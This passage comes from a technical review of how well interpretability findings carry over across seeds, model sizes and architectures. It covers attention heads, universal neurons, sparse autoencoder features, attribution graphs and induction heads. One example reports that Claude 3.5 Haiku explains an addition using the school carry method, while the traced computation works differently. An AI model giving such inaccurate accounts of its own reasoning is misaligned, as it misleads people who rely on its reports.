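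Because a head's number means nothing in another model, they compared heads by where they attend. On a prompt p, a head's attention pattern is a table A(p), in which each row gives the share of attention that one token pays to itself and to each earlier token. To score a head h from one model, Bali and colleagues

1. took another model and computed the cosine similarity between h's table and the table of every head in the same layer (1 if the tables are identical, 0 if they don't overlap at all),
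2. averaged these similarities over 100 prompts,
3. kept only the highest average, which belongs to h's best match,
4. repeated this for all the other retrained models and averaged the results.

As a formula,

Sₕ = average over the other models of [ maxⱼ ( average over p of cos(Aₕ(p), Aⱼ(p)) ) ]

If a head's best matches in three other models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its stability is 0.8.

In an 8-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth and then rose again. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was 40–80% of the way up. In GPT-2 small, this range includes the S-inhibition heads, which the IOI circuit requires. When Bali and colleagues let a head match any head in any layer, the scores rose only slightly. Most heads still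 matched one at about the same depth, but middle-layer heads more often matched one a layer or so away. Trott's previous-token heads similarly moved between neighbouring layers from seed to seed.

The layers with high stability scores were also the ones whose heads most resembled each other. If all eight heads in a layer spread their attention in much the same way, each will have a good match in any other model, so a score of 1.0 doesn't show that eight distinct heads have reappeared. The measure also has a floor above zero, since the first token of a prompt can only attend to itself. For this reason alone, a head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the current token have a similarity of 0.2 on a five-token prompt, compared with 0.02 on a 50-token prompt. Stability fell sharply between 5 and 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute this to longer prompts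 giving heads more ways to differ, but the higher floor on short prompts may explain some of the fall. Like Trott's scores, these scores don't measure what a head copies.

Bali and colleagues also ablated each head and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They conclude that as layers get deeper, unstable heads matter more relative to other heads in the same layer. If so, the heads that matter most would be among the hardest to find again in a retrained model. But they describe the correlations within each layer as small and somewhat noisy, and most layers had only 8 or 16 heads to correlate, so the conclusion is tentative but worth investigating further.

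Switching the training algorithm from Adam to AdamW, which applies weight decay differently, had a clearer effect. Weight decay steadily pulls all the weights towards zero. Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, had been less stable in almost every configuration. With AdamW, heads became noticeably more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP blocks, while prediction quality hardly changed. AdamW is already standard for training language models, so heads in widely used models may be more stable than those trained with plain Adam.

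The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because Bali and colleagues measured the stream with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. CKA ignores rotations, so two streams can score 1 even if the direction that represents "plural" in one represents nothing in particular in the other. This could happen because rotating the stream changes little if every component that reads from it or writes to it rotates too. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post by an independent researcher, reports that the streams of two transformers trained from different seeds differed by what looked like a completely random rotation, although the models computed the same function. Retrained models with a stable residual stream thus hold similar information, but someone who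 has found a useful direction in one model would still have to find it again in the next.

### Neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 small models and five GPT-2 medium models, each trained from its own seed. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the others. Some correlation will appear by chance when a neuron has tens of thousands of candidates, so they also repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other model. A neuron's score is

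excess correlation = average best correlation with real neurons − average best correlation with mixed ones

They called a neuron universal if its score exceeded 0.5. For example, if a neuron's best matches in the four other models have an average correlation of 0.8, and its best matches among the mixed neurons average 0.2, its score is 0.6 and it counts as universal.

In a GPT-2 medium model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed the cutoff, about 1.3%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know why. The exact share depends on the cutoff, which they admit has no principled basis. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison for GPT-2 small with less text and found 11.3% at a cutoff of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. At any of these cutoffs, the great majority of neurons have no close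 counterpart.

The universal neurons are unusually easy to interpret. The most common type responds to a single word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron fires on the letter by itself and more weakly on tokens that begin with it. Others respond to the previous token (for example, whether it contained a comma), position in the text, grammatical features such as plurals, or topics such as medicine or places in Canada.

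Some neurons are easier to understand by their effects than by what activates them. One neuron lowers the probability of every number between 1700 and 2050, and so of most years. Surprisingly, neurons of this type fire more often when the next token is in the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that several neurons raise or lower the probability of a year, and that their combined estimate is better than any one neuron's. A few neurons adjust the model's confidence while hardly changing which tokens it ranks highest. Others make an attention head attend to the first token, which effectively switches the head off because most heads output very little when attending there.

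The overall arrangement of neurons was much more consistent across seeds than the individual neurons were. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that promote a particular set of tokens became common from about halfway through the layers, and neurons that suppress a set outnumbered them in the last few. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four seeds of a small language model also shared their large-scale organisation but differed in details that the paper doesn't explain. Someone who studies one seed can therefore predict roughly what kinds of neurons a given layer of another seed will contain, but not most of the individual neurons.

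Nandan and colleagues followed five GPT-2 small models from 100,000 to 300,000 training steps and found that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. To test whether these neurons matter, they set all of them to zero. This changed the models' predictions substantially, and the neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. Setting all the other neurons to zero reportedly changed very little. That is hard to believe as described, because it would mean GPT-2 small barely needs about 94% of its neurons, and Wang and colleagues found that the model could not do IOI without its later MLP blocks. The result for the universal neurons is more plausible and fits other evidence that GPT-2 small relies heavily on its first MLP block.

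A low share of matching neurons also doesn't prove that the models represent different things. If a model spreads a "places in Canada" feature over six neurons, and a retrained copy spreads it over six others in different proportions, none of these neurons will have a close match. Sparse autoencoders should solve this problem by recovering the feature however the model spreads it over neurons.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

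The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns also depend on the SAE's own random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same language model, varying only the SAEs' starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to make the paired directions as similar as possible, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

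Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on one MLP block of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features, and two SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia block, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features looked sensible. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner in another SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations, not a list of the features the model really uses.

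Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that researchers can make SAEs much more consistent and should treat this as a priority. They measure consistency by pairing up the features of two SAEs and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. With well-chosen settings, SAEs on Pythia-160M reached about 0.80. This isn't directly comparable to 42%, because a high average can include many features with no close match. If 80% of the pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the other 20% have 0.2, the average is still 0.80. Song and colleagues also used smaller SAEs, and for each type they picked the settings that gave the most consistent results.

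Common features were much more consistent than rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.96 for the features that fire most often and 0.51 for the rarest. This is a problem for safety research, where the feature of interest may well be rare.

Paulo and Belrose found ordinary SAEs more consistent than TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest features and drop the rest instead of using a penalty. Song and colleagues found the opposite. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also found ordinary SAEs more consistent, but those SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. Part of the disagreement may come from averaging over all features, since Song and colleagues' ordinary SAEs had many features that rarely fired, and these lowered the score.

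Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of one GPT-2 model, enough to estimate how likely each feature is to reappear. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. The average chance of reappearing was about 75%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to details of spelling and punctuation.

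They attribute much of the instability to related features sharing a small region of the model's activation space. Two SAEs can describe such a region equally well with different sets of directions, just as two surveyors can map the same field with grids at different angles. In an artificial dataset, features that shared a two-dimensional plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the others nearly always reappeared. In GPT-2, the unstable features fell in much the same region from run to run, but that region took up about 60% of the available dimensions, so some overlap would occur by chance.

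More training data makes SAE features more stable, but only up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B. With 5 million tokens, the SAE already reconstructed the activations almost as well, but only 2% of its features closely matched those of the large run. With 50 million, 29% did. An SAE can therefore pass the usual quality checks long before its features settle. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. Pooling the features of several SAEs, keeping those most likely to reappear and briefly training a new SAE that started from them worked better than adding data. The new SAE was more stable and reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary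 TopK SAE.

Two features whose directions match well may still do different things, because they may fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image models by removing a feature and, separately, its partner from another SAE. A pair passed if the two effects on the model's output differed by no more than half the size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners.

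### Instability of the tool and instability of the model

None of these SAE studies measured how much retraining the language model changes the features. Each compared SAEs on the same model, so any differences came from the SAEs themselves. Song and colleagues showed how such differences can arise, using artificial data with exactly 80 true features. SAEs with room for 160 features recovered the true ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.95, but scored only 0.77 when compared with each other. The spare features allowed several good ways to represent the same true features, so runs could differ.

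These results set the baseline for any comparison of retrained models. Two SAEs trained on a single copy of Pythia-160M share only 42% of their features. If SAEs trained on two different seeds of the model shared 35%, after correcting for any rotation between the models, most of the disagreement would come from the SAEs rather than from differences between the models.

The features that recur in a trained model depend on something the model has learned, though, and not only on the tool. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, stable features all but disappeared, although automatic explanations of the features still scored well. Heads and neurons avoid most of the tool's influence because they are part of the model itself, and no second network has to find them. When a head or neuron has no counterpart in a retrained model, either the models really differ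 or the definition of a counterpart is too strict.

There is little evidence from larger models, and it concerns their outputs. For *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a 2026 conference talk, Smith, Reddy and Schwab trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and variants of it that differed only in initial weights, data order or data subset. The variants gave different next-token probabilities, but these became more alike as training went on. Despite the title, the published abstract describes no comparison of heads, neurons or features. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could tell which of several models had written a text even when the models differed only in initial weights or data order, though this became harder after longer training.

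Models that behave alike can also use different algorithms. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) examined models that had learned to work out the order of some objects after a series of swaps. The models tended to learn one of two algorithms. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, and model size had little effect on which one they learned. Retraining can thus change the algorithm as well as the parts that carry it out, at least on a task with two good solutions.

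### What a circuit would keep

Circuits made of attention heads are the most likely to reappear when a model is retrained from a different random start. A retrained small GPT-2 will probably have heads with similar attention patterns at similar depths, with looser matches in the middle layers. Researchers would still need to retest what each head copies. Nobody has measured this kind of stability across dozens of seeds in a model close to the size of current ones.

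A circuit made of individual neurons would mostly be lost in a retrained model. If 4% of neurons have a close counterpart there, a circuit of 20 typical neurons would keep about one of them. Neurons that detect particular words or adjust the model's confidence are the most likely to reappear, so a circuit that depends on them would keep more of its neurons than the average suggests.

A circuit diagram built from SAE features may change when a new SAE is trained on the same model. With an average 75% chance that a feature reappears in the new SAE, a circuit of ten features would keep seven or eight of them. It would keep all ten only about 6% of the time if each feature reappeared independently. Circuits probably keep somewhat more of their features than this, because the features that matter most are also the most stable. Researchers can avoid the problem within one model by using the same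 SAE throughout, but a retrained model needs a new one.

All these estimates cover the parts of a circuit but not the connections between them. Olah and colleagues wanted evidence that the same weights link the same features in many models. Matching heads, neurons or features one at a time can't provide it, because a retrained model could have a counterpart for every part of a circuit and still connect them differently.

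## From small models to large ones

Circuit researchers usually hope that studying a small model closely will teach them something about one hundreds of times larger. This can fail in three separate ways: the methods may stop working, the large model may use different mechanisms, or it may use familiar ones in a form too complicated for anyone to understand.

### Patching in a 70-billion-parameter model

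Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied the standard methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with more than 500 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D. Versions of Chinchilla with 1 and 7 billion parameters picked the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, while the 70-billion-parameter version got 68%. The smaller versions therefore provided no circuit to look for in the largest one, and the study could test only whether the methods still worked on a model of that size.

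For each of the model's roughly 5,200 attention heads and MLP blocks, the researchers measured how much its output directly raised the logit of the correct answer letter relative to the average logit of the four answer letters. Forty-five components accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers copied those components' activations from a run on one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

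Lieberum and colleagues had less success explaining what the components compute. The "correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these heads look for an item's position in the list, such as "third option", whatever its label. On ordinary questions, they could compress the signals that determine where the heads attend to just three dimensions without any loss of performance. They then replaced A to D with random letters. The compressed heads should have worked as well as before if the three dimensions encoded only list position, but they recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads apparently respond to both list position and the particular letters A, B, C and D.

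By 2023 it was clear that researchers could use patching on a model of this size, at least for the last steps of a simple task. The problem was that the explanation fitted the original questions but only partly fitted slightly different ones, which can happen in a small model too.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

We can know that a head or MLP block matters without knowing what it computes, and an MLP block in a large model does many things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced a method, developed at Anthropic, that replaces the MLP blocks with features a person can label.

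The method starts from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It takes what goes into an MLP block and predicts what comes out, again through a few active features, so it imitates the computation itself. In Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With x(l) for the residual stream at layer l and ŷ(l) for the predicted MLP output there,

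a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) · x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) · a(1) + D(2→l) · a(2) + … + D(l→l) · a(l)

where a(l) lists the activations of the features that read at layer l, E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training works much as it does for a sparse autoencoder, except that the target is the real output of the MLP blocks.

The researchers then explain one output on one prompt as follows.

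1. They swap the MLP blocks for the transcoder. In an 18-layer research model, the result had the same top prediction as the original 50% of the time, on tokens that the original got right without being very confident.
2. Because 50% isn't good enough, they correct the swapped model for this one prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed terms, and freeze each head's attention pattern and the rescaling steps at their values in the original run. The outputs now match exactly.
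3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With everything else frozen, the contribution of feature s to feature t is the activation of s times a fixed weight. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1.5. All such contributions, with those from the error terms and the prompt's tokens, add up to the feature's total input.
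4. They prune the resulting network, called an attribution graph, which can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.
5. They group features with similar roles by hand.
6. They go back to the original model, suppress or boost a group of features, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the outputs are guaranteed to match after the second step, so a match there is not evidence about the mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to the original and the corrected model, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but became less similar with every layer after that.

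Researchers have run the method on a commercial model, but it takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder on one H100 chip takes about 210 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion, using 2.5 times as many features and three times as much text. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, several groups have since re-implemented attribution graphs for open models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters.

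### What the graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their transcoder had 30 million features.

One of their simplest cases is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer or worked it out in two steps. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin is also active. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a prompt about Oakland, the output changed to "Sacramento".

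Other cases were less predictable. When the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible last words, such as "rabbit", were active before the line began in about half of the poems the researchers examined. In 25 randomly chosen poems, activating the features for a different word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the sum as roughly 92 while another computed the last digit, 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1.

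Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. They describe the cases as existence proofs, which seems right. Each graph explains a single output on a single prompt, so it supports a narrower claim than the IOI circuit, whose discoverers tested it on a whole class of sentences.

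Some of the failures occur because freezing the attention patterns leaves out why a head attended where it did. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is central to how an induction head works. So a method built for large models misses the best-understood mechanism in small ones. It also fails on multiple-choice questions, where the model uses attention to choose the letter. Lieberum and colleagues had been able to study such questions with patching.

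The features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had more specific features. A small change to the prompt may therefore produce a graph with different features even if the model does the same thing.

Large models are also hard to compare with small ones because researchers have mostly studied them with different methods. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, is a useful check because it applies attribution graphs to the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, whose circuit researchers had already studied at the level of neurons. The earlier work had found neurons that raise the logits of years after the one in the prompt and lower those of years before it. Goodfire also found features related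 to the task, but one of the most influential favoured large numbers whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. Both studies used the same model, so the difference came from the method, or from choosing features on a single prompt about the year 1711. If the second study had used a larger model, readers might easily have attributed the difference to size.

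### The same model family at two sizes

Using one method at both sizes avoids that problem. Ameisen and colleagues traced addition in Haiku and in their 18-layer model and found similar families of features, with both models splitting the work into a rough estimate of the sum and an exact calculation of its last digit. The smaller model's features were less precise, which may explain why it got 98.6% of the sums right while Haiku got all of them right. This fits the evidence from Pythia, where the main steps of the IOI algorithm recurred in models of several sizes.

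Lindsey and colleagues compared how Haiku and a smaller model handle different languages. They began with prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of Haiku's computation used features that respond to the same idea in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language, though they had to set the new features to six times their normal strength. Of the 27 multilingual features they identified, 20 were active on all three prompts but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so comparing the graphs alone would have understated how similar the three computations were.

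For paragraphs on many topics, they then calculated the Jaccard index between the features active on a paragraph and those active on its translation, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The overlap was highest in the middle layers and greater in Haiku than in the smaller model, especially between languages that don't share an alphabet. Overall, Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that the smaller model did.

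Two models are too few to establish a trend, and each needed its own transcoder, so some of the gap could come from differences between the transcoders. If the result holds up, though, findings from small models will be harder to apply to large ones. A small model might handle a task in English and Chinese through mostly separate features, while a large one might use mostly shared features. The small model's English circuit would then be a poor guide to which parts of the large model also matter in Chinese.

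### Induction heads and function vector heads

Induction heads recur across model sizes in one sense. Yin and Steinhardt looked for them in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, 2025). The heads that most resembled induction heads did so about equally strongly in all 12 models.

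What changed was how much they mattered. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates. Suppose a prompt gives ten words with their opposites and then a new word. A function vector head's output represents something like "give the opposite", and adding that output to a run with no useful examples can make the model do the task anyway. To score a head, the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrated anything, then patched in the head's average output from intact prompts for the same task:

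score = P(right answer, with the head patched) − P(right answer, without patching)

If patching raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 20%, the head scores 0.15.

Induction heads and function vector heads are easy to confuse, because heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function vector heads, and did the reverse. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the heads. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. The gap widened with model size, and in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy a lot.

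Olsson and colleagues, who had made the case for induction heads, had warned that their evidence in large models was mainly correlational. Their study and Yin and Steinhardt's also measured different things. When Yin and Steinhardt used the earlier study's measure, the gap in loss between early and late tokens, they found that induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. So induction heads may well help a large model predict ordinary text but contribute little when it has to infer a task from examples.

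Yin and Steinhardt see their results as a challenge to strong universality. The results also matter to anyone looking for a known circuit in a new model, because the shift appeared only in the ablations. Induction scores stayed roughly level as model size increased, and function vector scores followed no clear trend. A researcher who scanned a large model for induction heads would find them, with scores similar to those in a small model, and could easily conclude that they did the same work.

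Training may explain part of the shift. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no heads had changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to a better mechanism, which the smallest model may lack the capacity to develop. This doesn't explain the function vector heads that never behaved like induction heads.

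These models also differed in design, even within one family, so comparing them by size partly compares their designs. Pythia 1B has 128 heads with 256 dimensions each, while the smaller Pythia 410M has 384 heads with 64 dimensions each. The highest function vector scores came from Pythia 1B and 1.4B, which have unusually large heads for their size, and Llama 2 had very low scores despite being the largest model.

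### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim about size in 2024, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it, increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in architecture, training data, or whether they process text or images. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. If the hypothesis is right, studying one large model should reveal more about other large models than studying one small model reveals about other small ones.

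The main evidence comes from comparing which inputs two models treat as similar. For each input x, a researcher finds the k inputs whose activations are closest to those of x in model A, does the same in model B, and counts how many appear on both lists:

overlap = average over x of |N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / k

If k is 10 and the two models share four of the ten nearest neighbours of a beagle picture, that picture's overlap is 0.4. Neighbours chosen at random from 1,000 other pictures would give about 0.01. The measure doesn't require matching neurons or directions, so it can compare a language model with an image model as long as each picture has a caption. Huh and colleagues found that overlap rose with capability.

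Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that many similarity scores rise with a network's width or depth even without real convergence. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled how inputs were paired between the two models, recalculated the score each time, and counted only similarity beyond the shuffled scores as evidence. After this correction, the trend with size largely disappeared for measures that compare the overall geometry of two representations. One of these was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Bali and colleagues used to compare residual streams across seeds. Their models were the same size, so the rise with size is less of a concern there.

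The trend held under the nearest-neighbour measure. But that measure captures only which inputs are neighbours, not how far apart they are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the original theory predicts agreement on distances too. Gröger and colleagues found no such agreement, even between close neighbours. They propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on shared neighbourhoods. Two large models might thus agree that a beagle is closest to a basset hound and a foxhound, but disagree about how close.

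Even the stronger version would support shared circuits only indirectly, since two networks can produce the same neighbourhoods through different computations. Shared neighbourhoods make it more plausible that two large models have features for the same things, but they give no reason to expect the same heads or connections.

### Attention design and size

Many researchers expect larger models to be harder to interpret, and in some experiments circuit estimates were less stable in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that a model's attention design matters more than its size.

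The paper compares two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. In Pythia, each attention head has its own queries, keys and values (the values are what it copies). Qwen2.5 saves memory by using grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 heads but only four sets of keys and values. Venkatesh ablated heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to cut a model's performance by 80%. A low count means that the task depends heavily on a few heads.

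| Model | IOI | Repeating a random sequence | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The difference between the families is large, and neither shows a steady rise with size. But the comparison can't show that grouped attention is the cause. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenization and training recipes, and that isolating the cause would take matched models trained with and without grouped attention. The prompts also differed, with Pythia completing factual sentences and Qwen2.5 answering questions.

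The head counts also use different units, because removing one set of shared values in Qwen2.5 cuts off six or seven heads at once, while one ablation in Pythia removes a single head. Venkatesh treats this as the reason grouped attention concentrates circuits. Part of the difference could equally come from how the heads are counted, though a factor of seven is much too small to reduce 50 or 93 to 1.

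A more serious worry is that the single head in Qwen2.5 may not be specific to these tasks. In the two larger models, the decisive head for both IOI and factual recall was in the first layer, which every later layer depends on. Removing it might damage almost anything the model does, in which case the head is better described as a part the model can't run without than as a circuit for recalling facts. The control for IOI was a randomly chosen head in a middle layer, which can't rule this out. Li and Subramani's specificity test could be applied here, by checking whether the same ablation also ruins unrelated tasks.

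Some of the numbers also look unreliable. Pythia-6.9B's count for factual recall was 93 on facts that every Pythia model could recall, but 4 on all the facts that it could recall itself. Pythia-160M did worse than chance at repeating a sequence, although Bayat Makou and colleagues had found working copying circuits in a model of that size. The paper also reports a sharp change in Qwen2.5's factual recall between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, based partly on the smallest model needing eight ablations, but its results table lists one. Removing all the heads in the first layer reduced the smallest model's accuracy by 36% and the other two models' by more than 90%, which is better evidence of some change, though it's hard to establish a threshold with only three models.

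The safer conclusion is that a model's size alone poorly predicts how concentrated its circuits are. If the attention explanation is also right, it is encouraging, because most leading models now use grouped attention or something similar. But concentration only makes a circuit easier to locate, and researchers still have to work out what the one important head is doing.

### Neurons that become more specific

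*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, made a more radical case that large models are readable. Cammarata had co-written *Zoom In*, which helped persuade the field that neurons mix unrelated concepts. The essay argues that this view was largely a misreading, and that researchers can study a network's own neurons without first untangling them with a sparse autoencoder or transcoder.

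In InceptionV1, a car feature spreads over several dog neurons, but Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses that combination of neurons. He attributes the unreadable neurons near the end of InceptionV1 to a design that trained its deep layers badly. With an improved architecture and the same size and training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

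He then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars, where a larger one had many for particular kinds of car. Superposition would instead predict that a smaller network, short of neurons, would use the same neuron for unrelated things.

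The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related ones and 2–4% remain unexplained, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable in 2023. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models. He argues that many neurons that look mixed grew outwards from a single concept during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

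*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested some of this more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert sub-networks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe, account for most of the model's performance. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that far outweighed the others. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used the descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. Anthropic researchers reported a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

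Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations are included. With a loose enough notion of relatedness, almost any neuron has one job. The 95% accuracy was for telling passages that activate a neuron apart from random text, which is fairly easy when the neuron responds to, say, Colorado. A harder test was to replace a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that such a replacement could repair. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really do mix unrelated things.

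Ameisen and colleagues had judged neurons less favourably in 2025. They compared transcoder features with neurons after setting the weaker activations to zero, which should have favoured the neurons if only strong activations matter. The features still did substantially better on automated tests of interpretability and produced simpler graphs. Better descriptions may have narrowed the gap since, but these studies used different models and tests, so they don't settle which unit is better.

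Readable neurons make it easier to analyze a large model from scratch, but they aren't enough to let researchers reuse a circuit from a small one. Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1–4% of neurons had a close match in a retrained model of the same size. Cammarata's own account implies that when the size changes, even a perfectly clear neuron may have no single counterpart. A circuit that runs from a wheel detector to a car detector in a small image model might correspond, in a large one, to dozens of connections between detectors for particular kinds of wheel and car. A researcher could still learn from the small circuit roughly what to look for, and perhaps in which layers, but not the large model's diagram or any distinctions that the small model never learned to make.

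## Across architectures and model families

A retrained or enlarged transformer still has attention heads, so a researcher can look for the same kind of head in it. A model with a different architecture may have no attention heads. Transformers from different developers have them, but tend to differ in training data, training recipe and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

### Induction without attention

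Mamba is a language model architecture that replaces attention with a running memory. A transformer can look back at every earlier token directly, whereas each layer of Mamba keeps a memory of fixed size, called the state, and updates it at every token. If cᵢ is the input to this memory at token i and hᵢ is the state afterwards, then

hᵢ = F(cᵢ) ∘ hᵢ₋₁ + G(cᵢ)

The first term sets how much of each entry in the old state to keep (∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry), and the second adds new information. Before this update, a short convolution blends each token with the three before it, so cᵢ already contains some local context.

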